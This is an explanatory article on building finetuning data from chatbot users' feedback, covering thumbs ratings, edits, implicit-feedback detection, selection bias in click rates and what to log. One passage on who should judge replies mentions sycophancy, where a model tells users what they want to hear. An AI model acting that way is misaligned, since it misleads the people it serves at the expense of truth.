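# Generating finetuning data from user feedback on chatbot conversations

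## What it means to train a chatbot on its users' feedback

Training a chatbot on user feedback means turning people's reactions to its replies into examples for further training of its language model. Users give explicit feedback when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, fill in a form or edit a reply. Developers have to infer implicit feedback from what users do or write next, such as complaining, rephrasing a request or saying thanks. The main alternative is paid annotation, in which a developer hires people to write and compare replies. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and still considered it unclear how to collect and use such feedback efficiently and without bias, especially where tastes and values differ.

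### A conversation as data

Chat software stores a conversation as an ordered list of messages. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, each message has a role, which records who produced it, and a content field, which holds its text. The common roles are the user, the assistant (the chatbot) and the system, which is used for standing instructions that usually come at the start. Each message from the user or the chatbot is called a turn. Before the list reaches the model, a template converts it into a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and generate. The template often adds special markers to show where each message begins and whose it is. The chatbot's reply is the model's continuation of this sequence.

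An annotation is a mark or comment attached to one chatbot reply, such as a rating, a reason, a correction, or a label that a person or another model adds later. The invented conversation below contains several.

A user asks for a database command that deletes accounts inactive for over a year. The chatbot replies with a command that deletes every account marked inactive, no matter how recently its owner last logged in. The user clicks thumbs-down and writes "you forgot the one-year limit". The chatbot then adds the missing condition, and the user writes "thanks".

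| Annotation | Reply it concerns | Type of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | First command | Explicit |
| "you forgot the one-year limit" | First command | Implicit, in a follow-up message; identifies the fault |
| "thanks" | Second command | Implicit, in a follow-up message; suggests approval |

Even this short exchange is hard to use. The thumbs-down applies to the whole first reply, although everything in the command except one condition may be right. The complaint is more precise, but it is logged as an ordinary message, so a person or program has to recognise it as feedback and connect it to the reply before it. The second reply could be used as a better answer to the original request, but because it was written after the complaint, it may open with an apology that would make no sense to a user who had not complained. "Thanks" could mean that the command worked, that it looked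 right, or only that the user is polite. Neither reply suggested listing the accounts before deleting them. A database administrator might consider that the worse fault, but this user gave no sign of noticing it.

### What finetuning changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is. First, pretraining sets the parameters using a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Finetuning then trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of examples, adjusting the parameters to make some replies more probable and others less.

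This is different from the chatbot repairing its command during a conversation. There, the complaint is part of the text that the model continues, so the model takes it into account in its next reply, but its parameters don't change. Another user who makes the same request tomorrow may well get the same faulty command. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models can often correct themselves after a user's follow-up message, but developers typically discard the interaction afterwards. Finetuning can carry the correction over to later conversations.

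Each finetuning example is called a training record, and its form depends on the training method. In supervised finetuning (SFT), a record holds an input and a reply, and training makes the model more likely to produce that reply. SFT therefore needs a good reply, which a thumbs-down does not provide. For the database request, a suitable record would hold the original question and a complete command.

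A preference pair holds two replies to the same input and a mark showing which is better. Here, the command with the one-year condition could be the better reply and the command without it the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on such pairs, making the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the better reply may still be wrong, since annotators can only choose among the replies in front of them.

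Thumbs buttons yield simpler data, a single reply labeled good or bad. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on these labels without pairing replies. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, describes such data as "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than preferences. In the paper's experiments, KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Much of that comparison used single examples made by splitting existing preference pairs, so it is better evidence for the training method than for the quality of clicks in a live product.

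A reward model is a separate model that takes a conversation and a reply and returns a score. Developers train it on human judgments and then use it in place of a human to label replies that nobody rated or to pick the best of several candidates. It can also guide reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot generates replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined several of these steps to make the InstructGPT models. OpenAI began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts with replies written by paid annotators. It then collected rankings of model replies to 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used the reward model for reinforcement learning. Annotators preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those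 of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### Users and paid annotators

About 40 contractors produced those rankings, ordering between four and nine replies to each prompt. OpenAI selected them with a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, two of them agreed on which reply was better only about 73% of the time.

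A user who clicks thumbs-down has not been trained to rate replies and follows no written standard. The user usually sees only one reply, and the click is the same whether they dislike it because it is wrong, because it is too long or because it refuses the request.

Paid work is expensive, however. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data, delivered over about six weeks, costs roughly $500,000, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. User reactions come from people's ordinary use of the chatbot, and most of the expense lies in finding, interpreting and cleaning them. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) add in *BlenderBot 3* that paid collection does not scale indefinitely and may miss what real users want to talk about. They also concede that many members of the public will not take the trouble to give adequate feedback,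 and that some will be hostile.

A more important difference is that users know what their requests were for, while annotators have to guess. In the database example, only the user can tell whether "inactive" means no logins or no purchases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors' reading of a prompt could differ from what its writer meant. The same problem arises in web search, where *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) uses the searcher's own judgment as the standard for checking everyone else's labels.

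Outsiders judge some things less reliably than others. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers held 314 conversations with chatbots and rated them, and outside annotators then rated 96 of the same conversations. Participants liked a conversation more when they felt that the chatbot's style resembled their own, with correlations of 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. The outsiders' ratings of stylistic similarity were only weakly related to what the participants liked, and the outsiders agreed little among themselves. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found moderate reliability in outsiders' pooled judgments of accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction, but much less for rapport. Outsiders are therefore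 a more plausible substitute for users when judging a database command than when judging a conversation about a bereavement.

Users can also miss failures. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) finetuned small models each night on the day's successful attempts, as judged by a second model that read only the customer's request and reaction. In one set of tests, simulated customers could see their conversation with a service agent but not the database in which the agent was supposed to act. The second model classified the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. Although that percentage is specific to the simulation, the problem is general, because a reaction cannot contain information that the user did not have. If the user has not yet run the second database command, their "thanks" does not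 show whether it works, whereas a paid expert with a test database could check.

Users and annotators often disagree about the same replies. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to assess replies from a public chatbot. The crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of the replies that users had liked and 82.5% of those that had drawn no reaction, so approval was only modestly more likely for a liked reply. They also approved of 53.2% of the replies that users had flagged as nonsensical. The figures do not show who was right, since the crowdworkers did not know the users' purposes and the users had not seen the crowdworkers' instructions.

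It is also an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answer. Lambert attributes this doubt to the researcher John Schulman. The concern is sycophancy, which means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. Someone who asks a question with an opinion already in mind may favour the reply that agrees with it. Having another person judge would reduce this bias, but it is awkward in a long conversation, where the next message depends on which reply came before.

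### The self-feeding chatbot

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that covered every step from conversation to retrained model. The system, a "self-feeding chatbot", made small talk by picking each reply from about 128,000 human-written ones, whereas current chatbots compose their own.

In the first stage, the chatbot learned to choose replies by training on conventional data, up to 131,000 examples of conversation between pairs of crowdworkers who were getting to know each other. A separate component learned to estimate whether the other speaker was satisfied, using conversations in which crowdworkers rated an early version's replies from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a rating of 1 as dissatisfied and 3 or more as satisfied, and discarded ratings of 2 to keep the two groups distinct. A thousand of these examples were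 enough to train it.

After deployment, the chatbot estimated the user's satisfaction at each step from its own last reply and the user's response to it. If the estimate was above 0.5, the system stored the user's message as an example to imitate of what a person would say at that point in the conversation. If it was below 0.5, the chatbot wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The system stored the user's answer with the conversation up to just before the poor reply, then cleared the history and invited the user to start a new topic. The researchers collected 60,000 examples of each kind and periodically retrained the chatbot on the old and new data combined.

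In the test, the chatbot had to pick the real human reply out of 20 candidates, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. With 20,000 of the original human conversation examples, accuracy was 30.3%, and adding both kinds of new examples from user feedback raised it to 39.7%. With all 131,000 original examples, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

About 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question improved its accuracy as much as 60,000 imitated messages did, although nearly half the answers in a sample of 200 were not usable as replies. Some were instructions such as "answer the question about having children!" Hancock and colleagues say the answers helped more because each one addressed a mistake the chatbot had made, while the imitated messages came from conversations that were already going well. Retraining the chatbot halfway through the collection of 40,000 answers, so that the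 second half addressed the newer version's mistakes, added 0.4 points.

To ask for feedback at the right moment, the chatbot had to estimate how satisfied the user was. Its confidence in its next reply was a poor signal of dissatisfaction, since a chatbot can be confident in a wrong reply or unsure which of two good replies to give. On a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the satisfaction component scored 0.84 and asking whenever confidence was low scored 0.56.

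When the researchers trained the chatbot on its own replies, its accuracy in the smaller setting fell from 30.3% to 22.7%, even though they kept only replies with favourable satisfaction estimates.

The experiment's users were crowdworkers told to chat naturally, which is a narrower setting than the word "deployment" suggests. Imitating them made sense only because either party in small talk could say almost any line. Most assistants do a different job from their users. An assistant that imitated the user in the database example would learn to request deletion commands and complain about missing conditions. Asking users what the chatbot should have said carries over better to such assistants, because the answer describes the assistant's side of the conversation.

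Since then, researchers have moved from collecting data with research chatbots to using the logs of deployed assistants. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) extracts feedback from WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of conversations with language models, because asking users directly can disrupt them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses people's edits to an assistant's output. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations in which users were never asked for a rating or a better answer.

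## Collecting ratings, comments and corrections

The most direct way to find out what users think of a reply is to ask them. They can answer with anything from a single click to a rewritten reply, and the answers most useful to developers usually take users the most work.

| Feedback | Cost to the user | Training record it can yield | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One click | A reply labelled good or bad, for KTO or a reward model | Which part was good or bad, and why |
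| Emoji reaction | One click and a choice of symbol | A similar label, or a reaction for a model to predict | Whether a heart means useful, funny or kind |
| Menu of reasons | Reading a list and choosing | A labelled reply with a type of fault | Where the fault is and how to fix it |
| Free text | Typing | Instructions for writing a better reply | Whether the comment is right and complete |
| Side-by-side choice | Reading two replies | A preference pair | Why one won, and whether either was good |
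| Edited or rewritten reply | Finding and fixing the fault | An SFT example or a preference pair | Whether the user checked the rest, and where new information came from |

Emoji reactions are as vague as thumbs, and hearts are much rarer, though developers value them for their link to users coming back.

Asking users to pick a reason from a menu narrows down their complaint, but some reasons are more reliable than others. The public website of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot from Meta, offered a menu after each thumbs-down. When crowdworkers reassessed the chatbot's replies for Xu and colleagues, they approved of 38% of those that users had marked off topic and 71% of those marked "other". A developer might reasonably train on the off-topic replies as bad examples and have someone check the ones marked "other".

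A written comment can identify exactly what was wrong with a reply. If a user writes "You forgot the one-year limit", a person or a model can use the comment to write a corrected command, which can then become the target in a training record. A choice between two replies shown side by side can be used without writing a correction, but the chatbot has to generate two replies each time, and users may choose one because it is longer or more flattering.

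Editing often takes no extra effort, because users of writing and coding tools have to fix the output anyway. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* treats one edit as three kinds of data. The edited text is an example for SFT, the original and edited versions form a preference pair, and the amount of editing gives a score.

But an edit may depend on something the model never saw. Suppose the user limits the deletion to European accounts because a colleague asked for that in a meeting. A model trained to produce the edited command from the original request would learn to invent conditions. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 patient encounters for which an AI product had drafted notes, and estimated that over 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained additions without direct support in the model's input.

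Because such notes are not public, the researchers tested the consequences with simulated edits to summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. Training on the raw edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' own on several measures, but also increased unsupported content. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits and those that reflected one clinician's taste before training, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed faithful to their input.

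### The FITS comparison

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung et al., 2022) collected several kinds of feedback on the same chatbot replies in a dataset called FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search). First, 152 crowdworkers proposed 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. Crowdworkers then picked a task and tried to complete it with a chatbot. Most versions of the chatbot could search the internet.

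The crowdworker rated each reply as satisfactory or not and, if it wasn't, wrote what was wrong. They then chose one of four options from a menu: the chatbot needed a better search query, it should have paid more attention to relevant search results, something else was wrong, or the reply was fine. Depending on the choice, the crowdworker wrote a better query, selected the useful part of the results or wrote a better reply. The chatbot continued from the correction, so one bad reply did not ruin the rest of the conversation. The researchers collected more than 210,000 messages from over 14,000 conversations.

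Researchers trained versions of two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of the feedback. Both chatbots have about 3 billion parameters. Crowdworkers then talked to each version and judged its replies.

| Feedback used for training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Better final replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
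| Corrections to the search steps | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Good/bad ratings, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good/bad ratings, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Search corrections and ratings, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

In reranking, a reward model picks the best of several candidate replies. DIRECTOR gives the language model a second output, which estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good reply.

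Corrections to the search steps helped more than any other single type of feedback, and adding ratings to them helped further. Crowdworkers blamed a poor search query for 11.9% of the original SeeKeR's replies. That share fell to 11.1% after training on better final replies and to 8.6% after training on corrected search steps.

The ranking of the other feedback types is less certain, because the training method changed along with the feedback. Ratings worked better than rewritten replies on SeeKeR but not on BlenderBot 2. The amounts of feedback also differed. In the first round of training data, all 38,523 replies had a rating, but crowdworkers had written better versions of only 6,601. Developers therefore can't use the experiment to work out how many ratings are as useful as one rewritten reply.

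All this feedback came from people paid to give it. The researchers suspected that such a detailed form would put real users off and thought lighter or more natural feedback might suit a public product better. Much of the same team later studied BlenderBot 3's public users, who could ignore the feedback buttons. In that study, Xu and colleagues got no significant gain from training directly on the thumbs ratings, but they did get one when they used the ratings to train a reward model and had it label the other replies.

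In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) examined how much a comment needs to contain. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into good replies to difficult questions and write three comments on each: one explaining how to fix the error, one only identifying the problem, and one saying only that the reply was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the replies.

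Qwen3-8B repaired 49% without any comment, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. For Gemini 3 Flash, which found most errors without help, the figures were 86%, 90%, 93% and 96%. These comments described real errors, which users' comments don't always do, and the experiment didn't train the models further. Still, the results suggest that even a bare thumbs-down can help a model write a better reply, and that a comment helps most when the model would struggle to find the error itself.

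### Feedback tools in current products

Feedback tools don't help if people can't find or understand them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a joint project with the online marketplace eBay, examined 40 products with generative AI features. The researchers documented the feedback tools in the 32 products that had them, which included ChatGPT, Claude and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Twenty-four eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, assessed a selection of the tools against 11 usability criteria.

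Some products hid the buttons in a menu or showed them only when the user hovered over the reply. Lists of reasons contained jargon such as "overactive refusal", and the staff found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Many products asked for details only after a thumbs-down. Some asked for different feedback on phones and computers, so their data would partly reflect which device people used. Options for reporting harm or bias were sometimes missing or hard to find. Any privacy notice usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and by then some products had already sent the vote.

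Frik and colleagues recommend a design that requires little effort from users. Labelled thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons appear directly below the reply, and users can send a vote without adding anything. Those who want to say more can choose several of six to eight plainly worded reasons, including "Other", or write a comment. Afterwards they see a thank-you message and have a few seconds to withdraw the feedback. A separate "Report a problem" option is for people who wouldn't think to use a thumbs-down to report something serious.

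The researchers tested a clickable prototype with 13 eBay users. Each watched a recording of an AI feature, imagined it had failed in a specific way and reported the problem while thinking aloud. Everyone noticed the thumbs when they were below the reply, and most people understood that the details were optional. But most didn't know or weren't sure that they could choose several reasons, and many overlooked the link for withdrawing feedback. Participants tended to read "unsafe" as a physical danger. The researchers reworded some of the options as a result.

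The most awkward finding for training is that people disagreed about what they were rating. When a reply combined text with recommended listings, some thought the thumbs rated only the listings, and others thought they rated the whole feature. Their clicks would look identical in a log, so a developer could mistakenly attach a complaint about a listing to a good paragraph.

The test measured whether people understood the form, not whether the design brings in more feedback or feedback that trains better models. The participants were 36 to 70 years old and reacted to imagined problems. eBay funded the research, employed two of the four authors and reviewed the manuscript, but the outside researchers ran the user tests.

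### Why raw approval rates mislead

Even with a good form, most replies get no rating. On BlenderBot 3's website, Xu and colleagues found that 31% of users gave feedback at some point, but they liked only about 2.3% of the chatbot's messages and disliked about 2.2%. These low rates are a problem because the rated replies aren't a random sample. People are more likely to click when something has annoyed or delighted them. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a rating exists depends on what the rating would have been.

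Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 replies and satisfies the user with 80% of them. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 5% of the time.

| | Replies | Share who click | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 80,000 | 1% | 800 thumbs-up |
| Dissatisfied | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 thumbs-down |

The raw approval rate is 800 out of 1,800, or 44%, so a chatbot that satisfies four users in five appears to fail more often than it succeeds. Collecting more clicks doesn't correct this, because a million replies would bring 8,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, which is still 44%.

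If the developer knows the click rates, the correction is simple. Dividing each count by its rate gives 800 / 0.01 = 80,000 satisfied users and 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 dissatisfied ones. For the percentage, only the ratio of the two rates matters. Here each thumbs-up has to count five times as much as a thumbs-down:

(800 × 5) / (800 × 5 + 1,000) = 80%

But the developer normally doesn't know the click rates and can't work them out from the clicks. The chatbot would get the same 800 and 1,000 clicks if it satisfied only 44% of users and everyone clicked 1.8% of the time. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) explains that the clicks provide two numbers, the total and the positive share, but there are three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the two click rates. Guessing the ratio between the click rates can make the estimate badly wrong.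 Assuming a ratio of two instead of five gives 62% satisfied, and assuming ten gives 89%.

A developer can get the missing information by having outside judges label a random sample of replies, whether or not users rated them. If users are satisfied with 80% of replies, 500 accurate labels would usually give an estimate within about 3.5 percentage points. The developer could then use that estimate and the clicks to work out the click rates. But outside judges may not share the users' view. Asking a random sample of users instead avoids that problem, but only if most of them answer.

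Morandi and Viswanathan tried a cheaper method that relies on two rough assumptions. It assumes that about 7% of satisfied users click, and that dissatisfied users click about two and a half times as often. They tested it by simulating biased clicks on replies that GPT-4 had already scored, 62.5% of which counted as good. The raw approval rate was 26%. Adjusting for differences in click rates between topics raised the estimate to 38%, and the method with the assumed click rates raised it to 55%, with a plausible range from 38% to 72%. But the method did worse than the raw rate when its assumption was wrong and satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked equally often, missing the true figure by 12.5 points rather than 2.5.

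Only about half of the feedback clicks from BlenderBot 3's real users were positive, yet crowdworkers approved of 83% of its messages. The two groups' different standards may explain part of that gap.

A raw approval rate can still help compare two versions of a chatbot, as long as people's clicking habits stay the same. Moving the buttons or adding a form after a thumbs-down could change those habits even if the replies don't change.

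Reweighting training data can restore the balance between good and bad examples, but it can't supply examples from people who never rate replies. If programmers rate replies and bereaved people don't, reweighting the programmers' ratings won't show what the bereaved people wanted. To find out, developers need annotations for a random sample of unrated conversations.

### What to log with each annotation

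Developers therefore need to log unrated replies as well as rated ones. For each annotation, they should also keep enough information to reconstruct what the user was reacting to:

- The model version, because a later version may no longer have the fault.
- The system prompt. A refusal that annoyed the user may have followed the operator's standing instructions.
- The full history up to the reply, including any files or search results the model received. "Shorter, please" is useless without the text it refers to.
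- The time, since a correct answer about current prices or office-holders can become wrong.
- The sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. An odd reply may be a product of a high setting.
- The user's consent status, including whether they allowed their data to be used for training.

The misunderstandings in the eBay tests are a good reason to store the wording and layout of the feedback form too. For a side-by-side choice, the log should include both replies and their positions on the screen, and for an edit, it should include the original draft. *MonitrLLM* (2026) argues for also recording what the user was trying to do and how they judged the outcome, which a transcript may not show.

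Companies mostly keep such logs to themselves. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes an attempt to build a public alternative. ShareLM combines existing open datasets with conversations that volunteers contribute through a browser extension, and by 2024 it held over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. Volunteers can rate a whole conversation or, in one of the two chat interfaces supported at the time, individual replies. The extension keeps conversations on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours so that the volunteer can delete any that should stay private.

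ShareLM's common format has fields for the conversation, model name, anonymous user ID, time and source, and stores ratings as additional metadata. It has no dedicated field for the system prompt or sampling settings, which an extension that reads a web page may not have access to. Some replies are harder to interpret without this information.

Other open collections vary in how much explicit feedback they contain. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), Arena Human Preference 140K pairs conversations from April to July 2025 with users' side-by-side choices. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from about 210,000 users but no preference labels, so researchers have to look for users' reactions in their later messages.

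## Finding feedback in ordinary follow-up messages

Developers can find implicit feedback in unrated logs by having a language model read the conversations and label each user message.

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) used the language model Mixtral-8x7B to find feedback in users' messages. The prompt contained a conversation, definitions of five kinds of feedback and a format for the answer. The model copied out each passage of feedback and labelled it with its kind. A script then discarded any answer whose passage didn't appear in one of the user's messages or whose label wasn't one of the five kinds. Each remaining label applies to the chatbot's reply just before the passage.

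The model needed the definitions to identify feedback. When the researchers asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693, none of which matched the 101 that a person had found in the same conversations. It often picked the user's original request, which came before the chatbot had replied.

### Five kinds of feedback

The researchers' taxonomy has one positive class and four negative ones. The examples here are invented reactions to the database command that deleted too many accounts.

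| Class | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again | "I want to delete accounts with no login for a year" |
| Point out an error, with a correction | Says what is wrong and how to fix it | "No, you forgot the one-year limit" |
| Point out an error, without a correction | Says only that the reply is wrong | "That's wrong" |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have included | "Does this check the last login?" |
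| Positive feedback | Thanks the chatbot or confirms that it did well | "Great, thank you!" |

Asking for clarification is the mildest negative class, since it suggests that the reply was incomplete rather than wrong. Rephrasing is hard to recognise out of context because the message looks like a new request.

The researchers left out a class for users who ignore a mistake and carry on, because such a message contains no feedback. Users who give no feedback aren't necessarily satisfied. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that inexperienced users often abandoned a failing conversation because they didn't know they could give feedback.

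One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback. Those 77 conversations had 101 instances of feedback, of which 37 were rephrased requests, 31 pointed out an error, 24 asked for clarification and 9 expressed praise.

A second person labelled some of the same conversations. The two agreed on what was feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

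### How often users react

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, re-attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages. Satisfied users tend to leave, so long conversations come disproportionately from people who are still trying to get what they want. The high percentage therefore doesn't show that replies get worse as a conversation goes on.

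The category is also broader than its name suggests. GPT-4o classified each message using only the message itself and the conversation's first request, without the chatbot's reply. It counted "i said 2000 + word", which is clearly a complaint about an essay's length. It also counted a message from a user who had first asked what hoods meant in a fictional world and then asked how different social classes there interpret them. That user may have been happy with the first answer and curious to know more. The 26.51% is therefore better read as the share of messages that develop or revise the original request than as the share that criticise a reply.

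Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, using the five classes above and a sixth for no feedback. They counted 165 of the 179 follow-up messages (92%) in the WildChat conversations as feedback. In Jin and colleagues' figures, re-attempts and praise together make up only about 45% of follow-ups. The hand-labelled sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two teams also defined feedback differently.

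Agreement within Liu and colleagues' team was fairly good. Two of them labelled about 54 of the conversations separately and reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message was feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on all six labels. People find it much harder to agree on whether a conversation succeeded. Two annotators for *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.25 when they judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task in WildChat conversations.

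Users seem to react often to coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) analysed logs from open-source developers and found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) looked for positive or negative sentiment in messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant, and found it in about 8% of turns. Searching for sentiment misses many corrections, because a developer can correct an agent without expressing any emotion. The search still found more than 13 times as many reactions as the thumbs buttons, which the developers used in 0.6% of turns.

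### How accurate the labels are

A detector's precision is the share of flagged messages that really are feedback, and its recall is the share of the real feedback that it flags. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' first detector flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, so its precision was 43%. There were 101 real cases, so its recall was 57%.

Some of the false alarms were debatable. One user asked how the chatbot worked and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector classified this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new question.

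The researchers then ran the detector on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and it marked 173,859 pieces of text as feedback. If its precision stayed the same, about 99,000 of them were not feedback. The researchers hoped the data would still be useful, and finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,448 replies the detector had marked as praised. GPT-4 rated the finetuned model above the original in 78% of comparisons. But finetuning on the same number of randomly chosen replies achieved 75%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on selecting praised replies.

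Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples for GPT-4o-mini. They tested it on short excerpts that always ended in feedback, and then on the harder task of labelling every follow-up message in whole conversations.

| Measure | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, feedback or not | 81.1% | 41.6% |
| Precision, feedback or not | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| Recall, feedback or not | 69.2% | 35.9% |
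| Accuracy, positive, negative or neither | 60.2% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy, all six labels | 47.4% | 49.0% |

The perfect precision on the easy test means little, because a detector can hardly raise false alarms when every message is feedback. On the hard test, about two-thirds of the messages in the feedback-or-not comparison were feedback, so flagging every message would have been 67% accurate, well above the detector's 41.6%.

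The hard test's accuracy figures are also difficult to compare with each other. Anyone who picks the correct label out of six has correctly judged whether the message is feedback, so a single set of labels can't score higher on the six-label question than on the yes-or-no one.

Newer detectors look better, at least for narrower tasks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to label 489,283 chatbot replies from WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, by what the user wrote next. When a reply made a checkable claim or recommendation, the model labeled whether the user accepted it, checked it ("Are you sure?") or challenged it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these replies.

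A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's labels on 200 messages it had labelled as checking, and 92% on 200 it had labelled as challenging. Both figures are much higher than Liu and colleagues' 61%, but they come from a single reviewer who saw only messages the model had flagged, so they don't measure how many checks and challenges the model missed. The name "accepting" also overstates agreement, since the label covers anyone who moved on without a visible objection.

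Several kinds of error recur, and some have simple remedies:

- **Pasted text.** Nam and colleagues' model often mistook error messages that developers had pasted into the chat for anger. They had a second prompt separate what the developer had written from the pasted log, and then judged only the developer's words.
- **Keywords.** A list of hostile words is a poor detector. In an audit for *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), only about 40% of the messages that such lists flagged were what the lists were meant to find.
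- **Next steps.** The labelling prompt in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) says what isn't pushback: giving the next step after the agent has finished, answering its question, or adding information it couldn't have had. It also tells the model to consider what the agent had just done and not to judge "from the tone alone".
- **Changes of mind.** Users sometimes contradict their own earlier requirements without saying so. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) found that models often classify such messages as normal dialogue. If the labels don't record the change, a reply that met the original requirements can look like a mistake.

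Correctly labelled feedback may still apply to only one person. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given clear feedback, but most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan recipe. In their later study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted feedback with a newer Qwen model and used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Gemini classified 47.9% as applying to everyone. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of 165 classifications.

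### Dissatisfaction that users don't express

All these detectors look for reactions that a reader can see. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well follow-up messages reveal what users privately think, using conversations in which ChatGPT users themselves marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify the messages users wrote right after those replies, which made up 17.8% of the 824 messages in the English data.

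The researchers scored each method by its precision averaged over different levels of recall. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best small models, trained on part of the data, reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1, given only a prompt, reached 26%. Showing GPT-5.1 the chatbot's reply as well as the user's message lowered its score to about 20%, apparently because it misclassified ordinary changes of topic as dissatisfaction.

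Some dissatisfied messages would be hard for anyone to recognise. For example, one user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, received them and then wrote "5 more". The useful clues also differed by language. In English, some methods improved when they could compare a message with the same user's previous one. In Polish, Spanish and Japanese, that comparison didn't help consistently, and the chatbot's reply was more informative. The samples in those three languages were very small, though.

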